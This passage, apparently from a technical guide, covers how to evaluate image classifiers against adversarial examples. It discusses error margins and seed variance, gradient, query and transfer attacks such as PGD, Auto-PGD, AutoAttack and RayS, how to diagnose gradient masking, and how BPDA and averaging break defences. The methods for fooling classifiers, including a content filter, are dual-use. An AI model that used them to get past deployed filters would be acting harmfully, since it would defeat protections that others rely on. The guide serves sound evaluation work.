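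It also remained unclear whether transformers or convolutional networks are more adversarially robust. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the standard transformer recipe, with its heavy augmentation, works poorly for adversarial training, so earlier tests may have underrated transformers. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found no advantage for transformers on CIFAR-10, but reported 38.61% on ImageNet against a previous best of 38.14%. Its comparisons of the two families used a specially developed recipe for the transformers and default settings for the convolutional networks, so tuning was again a confounder.

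### Sampling error

Even a perfectly matched comparison uses a limited number of test images. If a model withstands the attack on a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the standard error and the usual 95% margin are

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \text{margin}=1.96\times\text{SE}.$$

For a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9.8 points on 100 images, 3.1 points on 1,000 and 1.0 point on 10,000. Cutting the margin to a third takes about ten times as many images, which requires a lot of compute when each image needs thousands of attack steps. The margin reflects only chance variation in which images are sampled, not the error from a weak attack.

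The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores combines the margins on each score. If each model scores about 50% on its own set of 1,000 images, the margin on the difference is 3.1 × √2 ≈ 4.4 points. The 0.47-point lead on ImageNet would be within the margin even if both results came from all 50,000 validation images, since the same calculation then gives about 0.6 points.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Ten cropped or blurred versions of each of 1,000 photographs make 10,000 images, but they give much less information than 10,000 separate photographs, because a photograph that is hard in one version is likely to be hard in the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for such groups. The correction tripled the standard error on one reading test for language models, which had many questions about each passage.

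### Paired tests

Attacking both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because some images are easy for both models and some are hard for both. Suppose 1,000 shared images include 60 that only design A gets right under attack and 40 that only design B gets right. On the other 900, both succeed or both fail, so those images cannot show which design is better. Design A leads by 20 images, or 2.0 points. With $b=60$ and $c=40$, the standard error of that lead is

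$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{99.6}}{1000}\approx 1.0\text{ point}.$$

The lead is therefore about 2.0 points instead of 4.4, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 4.0 points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 if the designs were equally good. Each of the 100 disagreements would then be like the toss of a fair coin. The usual approximation gives $(60-40)^2/100=4.0$, which corresponds to a probability of 4.6%. An exact calculation gives 5.7%. These probabilities fall on either side of the conventional 5% limit, so it is more sensible to test more images than to pick the more convenient result. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the lead would be 2.0 points with a margin of 0.6, and any version of the test would leave little doubt.

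A tester who tries many designs needs a stricter significance threshold. If 20 variants of a regulariser all do nothing, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

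### Repeated training runs

A paired test compares two trained models, but the developer's claim is about two designs. The same design can produce different models because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a mean robust accuracy of 52.6% over five runs of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five runs on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%.

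With a standard deviation of 0.18 points across seeds, the difference between two runs of the same design has a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2 ≈ 0.25 points, so gaps of up to half a point will be common. The 2023 paper's method averaged 54.91% over five runs, 2.3 points above plain training, which is far more than the choice of seed could explain.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ when runs have a standard deviation $s$, a tester needs roughly $16(s/d)^2$ runs of each design. For $s=0.18$ and $d=0.5$ that is about two runs, although three to five are safer because two runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Repeating only the attack is no substitute for these runs. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on the same models and found almost no change.

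The fair figure for a design is the mean over many training runs, not the score of its best run. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points of clean accuracy. But the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

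Robustness can vary far more than clean accuracy across random seeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, each with a different seed. They used a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image alters the network's answer. The program found proofs for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks, while clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. With that much variation in robustness, detecting a 10-point improvement would take over 130 runs of each design. Eleven papers had claimed improvements of this kind, none larger than 9.85 points, without reporting confidence intervals.

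The study used only 100 images per network, and none of the networks was trained for robustness. Models with such training may vary less. But many proposed design choices are meant to work without adversarial training, so a tester should not assume that models using them vary as little as adversarially trained ones.

Seeds are only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the initial weights affected results about as much as the search for good settings did, and usually less than the choice of data. They recommend varying all of these between runs. For a design choice, that means drawing a new data split and repeating the search for each run where the budget allows, and doing the same for the baseline.

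## Choosing the attacks and running them

Once the models are comparable, the tester needs attacks that match the attacker that each claim assumes. An attacker who has the model's weights can use its gradients. One who can only query the model has to work from its outputs, and one who can submit only a single image has to prepare it on another model.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used for training, is also the most common test against an attacker with the weights. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it repeats the update

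$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves any colour value outside the budget or the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest allowed value. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For the linear classifier in the first section, a single step of size ε gives the best possible attack. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes many smaller steps.

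The step size is hard to choose. If it is too small, the attack may run out of steps before it finds an adversarial example, and if it is too large, the attack jumps back and forth over good solutions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticise standard PGD for keeping the step size fixed regardless of how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising.

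Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole perturbation budget, and each update adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, so the attack explores widely at first and then makes finer adjustments.

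Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most successful version of PGD.

### The loss and the target

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With a loss that Croce and Hein designed, Auto-PGD's average fell from 54.00% to 48.53%.

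A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit and written $z_i$, and turns the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big).$$

When the model is nearly certain of the correct answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 2. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers but lowers the second class's probability to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Standard single-precision arithmetic cannot store a number that small, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

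This happened with a 2019 CIFAR-10 model that had 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy to only 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a version of the new loss. Croce and Hein also found that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective on this model.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

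where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For logits of 10, 8 and 2 with the first class correct, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 after multiplication by 100. It becomes positive once the model gives a wrong answer. Without the denominator, the formula is the older margin loss. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. But DLR needs at least three classes, so the marketplace's filter, which can only accept or block, would have to use the margin loss.

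An attack can also target a particular wrong class, even when any wrong answer would count as success. For the targeted version of DLR, Croce and Hein replace the highest wrong logit in the numerator with the target's logit and use $z_{(1)}-(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$ as the denominator. They try the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by 12.5 points. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one ran five times.

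### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD looks for a harmful change within a given budget. A minimum-norm attack, which also needs the weights, looks for the smallest harmful change:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta.$$

The attack records the size of the smallest successful change it finds for each image, with zero recorded for images the model already misclassifies. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images for which that size exceeds ε. One run therefore gives a result for every budget, which is convenient when the developer has not chosen a budget.

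The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves the image towards it. The original version computes a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Croce and Hein use a version that targets one wrong class at a time. Because FAB's images lie on or very near the boundary, small random variations in a model's outputs can undo the attack, and the images are poorly suited to fooling a different model.

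### Attacks without the weights

Square Attack suits an attacker who can see the model's scores but not its weights. It alters a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model, and keeps the alteration if the scores have moved towards a mistake. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. It uses no gradients, so the number of queries measures the attacker's effort.

The marketplace's second claim concerns an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected". Square Attack uses the model's output scores, which this attacker can't see, so the tester should use a label-only attack such as RayS. *RobustBench* notes that RayS tends to overestimate robustness by white-box standards, but that isn't a reason to avoid it here, because the claim doesn't cover white-box attackers.

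For the third claim, the tester runs a white-box attack such as Auto-PGD on a substitute model and uploads the resulting adversarial example. The attack takes no queries to the filter, but the tester has to train or download the substitute, and the choice of substitute affects how well the attack works. In the *RobustBench* experiments, adversarial examples made on ordinary models transferred well to both ordinary and robust models, while those made on robust models transferred well to other robust models but poorly to ordinary ones. A tester who used only adversarially trained substitutes could therefore make an ordinary filter look much safer than it is.

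### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four of these attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives each attack's settings and the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 models from 2019 when Croce and Hein ran that attack alone at a budget of 8/255. Model A has a clean accuracy of 89.69% and model B 92.80%.

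| Attack | What it needs | Maximum per image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Weights | 100 steps | 61.74% | 59.09% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Weights | 900 steps | 59.54% | 33.61% |
| FAB, targeted | Weights | 900 steps | 60.12% | 31.19% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 queries | 66.63% | 64.22% |
| All four | Weights | All of the above | 59.53% | 29.35% |

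Under the cross-entropy attack alone, the two models look about equally robust, and model B's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 58.6%. The other two gradient attacks roughly halve that figure. Combining all four attacks lowers it by almost two more percentage points, because they succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. They measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The developers of the remaining model had run PGD 180 times with 200 steps each, and the accuracy they reported was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Croce and Hein nevertheless recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

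*RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. The organisers run the attack themselves instead of accepting developers' figures. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they use a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the ranking also lists that lower figure.

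The ranking excludes three kinds of model. The first has zero gradients, for example because it rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, so gradient attacks have no direction to follow. The second includes randomness, so it can give different answers for the same image. The third solves an optimisation problem for every input, and getting gradients through that process is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. The organisers argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably.

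These rules exclude several design choices that developers propose as defences, such as leaving dropout on after training or picking a random ensemble member for each query. AutoAttack still produces a score for many such models, but that score is less authoritative than one from *RobustBench*.

### Restarts and stopping rules

Restarting an attack from another random point helps when success depends on luck. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took 18 images on which its own attack had succeeded and AutoAttack had failed, and ran AutoAttack on them with 100 different seeds. AutoAttack failed on ten of the images in every run, and succeeded on each of the others in between 5% and 47% of runs. At a 47% success rate, the chance that ten runs all fail is only 0.2%, but at 5% it is 60%. Some weaknesses therefore take many restarts to find,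 and for the ten images on which AutoAttack never succeeded, a different attack is a better use of computation.

In a white-box test, the attack can stop at the first success, which saves computation. For a transfer attack, continuing is better, because an image that barely fools the substitute may not fool the target. An attack should also keep its best image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that many implementations return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one was better.

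Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They found five programming errors and large differences between implementations of the same attack. They limited the number of forward and backward passes rather than the number of steps, because some attacks use several passes per step. A tester who compares attacks should also limit passes.

### Plotting accuracy against steps and ε

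To see whether an attack has converged, the tester can plot robust accuracy after, say, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, counting an image as misclassified if the attack has succeeded at any step so far. Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each step count, because its step sizes depend on the total number of steps. If the curve is still falling at 1,000 steps, the attack needs more steps.

A flat curve is weaker evidence, because a different attack might still do better. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on well-known robust models. The loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached, whatever the step size. The tester should therefore add curves for another loss and another kind of attack. On model B, a cross-entropy curve might level off near 59% while the DLR curve keeps falling to 34%. The result is more believable if all the curves flatten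 at about the same height.

A second plot shows robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and cannot rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey. The model gives that grey image a single answer, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If accuracy under attack is still 30% at that budget, the attack has missed changes that would fool the model.

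The linear classifier, with its scores again spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero, shows what a weak attack does to this curve. The best attack moves each score by $30.72\,\varepsilon$, and one that gets only 75% of the signs right moves it half as far:

| Budget | Accuracy under the best attack | Accuracy under the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82% | 97% |
| 4/255 | 52% | 82% |
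| 8/255 | 0% | 52% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% |

The weaker attack needs twice the budget to reduce accuracy to the same level. Both attacks eventually reduce accuracy to zero, so reaching zero at a large budget doesn't prove that an attack is strong at the budget in the claim.

Cinà and colleagues turn the gap between two such curves into a score. Let $\rho$ be the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best available attack reduces accuracy to zero, and let $A_a$ and $A_*$ be the areas under the curves of attack $a$ and the best attack up to $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality of attack $a$ is

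$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best attack and 0 for one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. The weaker attack on the linear classifier scores 0.38. For deep networks nobody knows the best attack, so Cinà and colleagues use the smallest successful change that any of their attacks found for each image. A high score therefore means only that an attack does nearly as well as all the tested attacks combined.

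### How much newer attacks add

On conventional adversarially trained models, newer attacks improve on AutoAttack only slightly. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. For nine of them, robust accuracy was between 0.07 and 0.18 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. For the tenth it was 0.99 points lower, which moved that model from third place to fifth.

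Xie and colleagues combined targeted Auto-PGD with a new attack whose loss is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability given to the correct class. Together, the two attacks beat AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, though never by more than 0.15 points, and took a quarter of the time.

The attack by Pan and colleagues lets the search exceed the budget ε by up to the current step size during the first ten steps of each block of 30. Only images within ε count as successes. This attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 models, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. AutoAttack took 177 hours on one graphics processor for one of the leading CIFAR-10 models, so a tester who has to attack several training runs of each design could use the faster attack on all of them and AutoAttack on a few.

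Among the 30 CIFAR-10 models for which Pan and colleagues list results, the largest improvement was 0.71 points. It came on a model that mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, the same model that lost 0.99 points in the tests by Xie and colleagues. A single model is weak evidence, but this result suggests that AutoAttack's error, which is small on standard networks, may be larger on the more unusual designs that developers tend to propose as defences.

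In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives extra passes to whichever attack raises the optimality score most per extra pass. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With up to 12,000 passes per image, the ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality over the whole curve on 10 of the 13 models. At the standard budget, it did so on only five. AutoAttack was 0.2 points better on average at that budget, even though it averaged at most 6,691 passes per image on each of these models.

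The ensembles did better under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At the standard budget, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, with an average gain of 1.5 points. The ranking of models also depended heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places as the budget ε varied, so a design's lead at one budget may not hold at another.

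Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new design with an established one. If the new design's curve after 4,000 passes lies below the old design's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new design, because more passes can only lower its curve. This works as long as the ensemble is about equally effective against both designs. Otherwise, another attack might lower the old design's curve further. All the attacks in these ensembles follow gradients, so the curves are unreliable for a model that masks its gradients.

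## Checking the attack and fitting it to the defence

Gradient masking, which leaves an attacker without useful gradients, is one of the main reasons a vulnerable model can look robust. Some developers mask gradients on purpose, and others do it by accident when they use an unusual layer or add noise.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The developers of all nine argued, but did not prove, that their models could withstand an attacker who had the weights. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of these completely and one partly.

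### Three causes

The simplest cause is a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose the linear classifier from the first section rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16/255 before computing its score. A tiny change to the image usually leaves every rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD's random starting point typically moves the score by only about 0.017, so if the scores of the rounded images lie between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero, the robust accuracy measured with PGD is 100%.

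The rounding gives no protection. When an attacker moves a colour value by 8/255, the rounded value has about a 50% chance of jumping to the next level, 16/255 away, and otherwise stays the same. The average change is 8/255, the same as without rounding. Over 3,072 colour values the jumps average out, so an attacker who knows the weights can still move the score by about 0.96, and the true robust accuracy is zero.

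Randomness in a model can also weaken an attack. If the model adds noise to each image or switches off units at random, its gradient differs from one run to the next, so a step that raises the loss for one random draw may not raise it for the next.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient of the whole loop is the product of the gradients of its passes. If each of 100 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.3, the result is about $10^{-52}$, which the computer rounds to zero. If each pass multiplies it by 3, the result is too large to store. Long computations are also more prone to mistakes. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, researchers have found wrong gradients in evaluations of defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small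 steps.

### Warning signs

A gradient attack that is working properly should pass several checks. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack that uses the model's weights should do at least as well as one that doesn't. Trying 100,000 random points should not turn up an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none. A much larger perturbation budget should give a much higher success rate, and an unlimited one should give 100%. Athalye and colleagues treat failure on any of these checks as a sign of gradient masking.

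They found such an exception in the developers' own results for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. A white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made using a different model reduced it to 67%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues pointed to an ensemble with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which allows changes large enough to turn every image plain grey.

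A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. For example, random outputs may hamper query attacks as much as gradient attacks, so comparing the two would not reveal the masking. *Auto-ART* describes the diagnosis of gradient masking as "still evolving", because no single procedure covers deterministic models, random ones, models that combine text and images, and agents.

Plotting the loss around an image can help show what is wrong. The tester chooses two directions, usually the one in which the attack moved the image and one other, changes the image by various amounts along both, and plots the loss as height. PGD can climb a smooth slope, but it has no gradient to follow on a plateau, and among sharp spikes the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss even nearby. For a random model, comparing a plot made with the random draws held fixed to one made without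 fixing them can show whether the spikes come from the noise or from the network itself. Each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional space around a single image, so a smooth plot is weak evidence that the attack works.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into numbers that a program can compute:

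| Problem | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use a substitute gradient |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points or random draws |
| Lost adversarial example | The attack found one but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
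| Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Poor substitute model | The image fools the substitute but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the substitute |
| Search stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

To measure instability, the program computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_s$ at $s=100$ random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. It then takes the average relative difference, capped at 1:

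$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right).$$

The tester checks for missing gradients and an unstable loss on about ten images before running the full attack, because either problem would make the attack a waste of time. The next three checks use the full attack's results. The tester runs the unlimited attack last, if the other checks have found nothing and the full attack still fails.

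Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on defences that other researchers had already shown to be weak. One was defensive distillation, a training method that makes the network's output probabilities so extreme that the gradients become numerically useless. Computing the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities reduced robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. Another was k-winners-take-all, an activation function that sets all but the *k* largest activations in a layer to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. The original attack triggered four indicators, and applying the matching remedies reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. These figures come from 100 images per model.

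The check with an unlimited budget may give false alarms. It flagged the evaluations of all six more recent robust models in the study, including five from *RobustBench*, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. But as the previous section showed, newer attacks have usually lowered the accuracy of such models by less than a percentage point. An attack can apparently do badly with an unlimited budget and still do well at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues also stress that a lack of alarms doesn't prove an evaluation is reliable, because the indicators detect only known problems.

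### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then check whether the attack finds one.

The tester keeps every layer of the model except the last. Around each test image, the tester draws some random points well inside the budget and others exactly ε away, then trains a new last layer to output 0 for the image and the inner points, and 1 for the points at distance ε. If the layer separates the two groups perfectly, every point in the second group is an adversarial example, since it is within the budget and is classified differently from the test image. Otherwise, the tester skips that image. The tester then runs the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified model. The attack must succeed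 on at least 95% of the images to pass.

The test problem may be so easy that any attack would solve it, so the tester also tries random points, about as many as the attack's queries to the model. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is good. Adding more inner points makes the problem harder. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a very hard version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. A good attack should then do far better than random search, and an attack whose success rate never gets near 100% has failed the test.

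Of the 13 published evaluations tested, 11 failed. In one, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because of a bug in the evaluation code. The network used batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of the images they process. The developers had not frozen those statistics, so the model kept changing during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack passed with a perfect score. On the real model, it reduced robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

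Another of the 13 defences used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the developers' attack targeted only the classifier. An attack on both parts at once lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. The code for one attacked the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot reveal this mistake, because the modified model classifies every unaltered image correctly. In the other case, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four other attacks seriously damaged the real defences but still failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks on those defences exist.

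### Substitute gradients and averaging

If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a similar step that has one, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Suppose a defence first transforms the image with a function $g$ and then applies a classifier $f$. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, as it is for rounding or mild compression, the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

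$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attack runs the real defence, including $g$, to compute the output, and leaves $g$ out only when computing the gradient. For the rounding classifier, the gradient is then $w$, which gives the attacker the sign of every weight, and robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues used the same method on thermometer encoding, replacing its abrupt steps with smooth ramps. The developers had reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50% with ordinary training and 80% with adversarial training. The new attack cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47% in the same study, so the encoding had made the adversarially trained model less robust. The developers had trained that model on adversarial examples from their own weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one. Any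 design choice that masks gradients can therefore weaken adversarial training as well as make the final test misleading.

For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation from the distribution $T$ that the defence uses, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are $k$ draws from $T$. One defence from 2018 resized each image at random and placed it at a random position on a blank background. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the developers dismissed an attack covering many of them as "computationally impossible". But the attack needs only a sample of the combinations at each step. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an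 attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

Averaging can also smooth a deterministic model whose output changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated each gradient of a k-winners-take-all network from 20,000 slightly different copies of the image. They reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16% with 100 PGD steps, so the k-winners-take-all activation function also undermined adversarial training.

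Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a deterministic defence that always shifts the apparent gradient away from the direction useful to the attacker. The paper tests it against two adaptive attacks, one of them Expectation over Transformation, and it held up better than two older defences under the stronger attack. Expectation over Transformation is a limited test here because it averages out randomness, and this defence has none. An attack that estimates the shift and corrects for it would be a more demanding test.

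### Changing the loss or removing an obstacle

Attacks that use the usual cross-entropy loss may work poorly against a defended model, especially one trained with a different loss. One defence trained the network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distances to those points directly instead of using cross-entropy, and reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 0.5%.

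No single loss is best for every model. The DLR loss from the previous section does well on most networks, but against one defence with a rejection class, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to only 20% with DLR, compared with 2% with cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues found that this model often gave nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes the denominator of DLR extremely small.

Sometimes the easiest approach is to remove the part of the model that makes it hard to attack, attack what remains, and test the resulting images on the full defence. One defence in the study by Tramèr and colleagues combined four loss terms to score each class, and its developers had attacked all four together without success. Only one term had much influence on the scores. An attack on that term alone, adjusted so that the defence's detector would also accept the images, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

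But if the simplified model differs too much from the real one, adversarial examples made on it may not work on the full defence. One defence compressed images as JPEG files, and its developers tested it by attacking the network without the compression. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that attack on a version of the defence, the model kept 74% accuracy. An attack that included the compression, using a substitute gradient, reduced accuracy to about 1%.

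Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and adding complications only when it fails, since the faults of a simple attack are easier to find. They broke all 13 defences they studied, although most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in privacy research, where defences against the reconstruction of training data can look effective because researchers test them with fixed attacks.

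### A full case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines several of these obstacles. Without adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10, comparable to the top three models on *RobustBench*, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, roughly five points above the previous best.

The defence starts by making copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It enlarges them all to the original size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy gets a random shift of up to three pixels, small random changes in contrast and colour, and random noise. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The defence is inspired by human eyes, which constantly make small movements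 and see most of a scene blurred.

The network then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly recognise a dog. But those attacks targeted the network's final output, and an attacker who knows about the extra predictions will target the earlier layers too.

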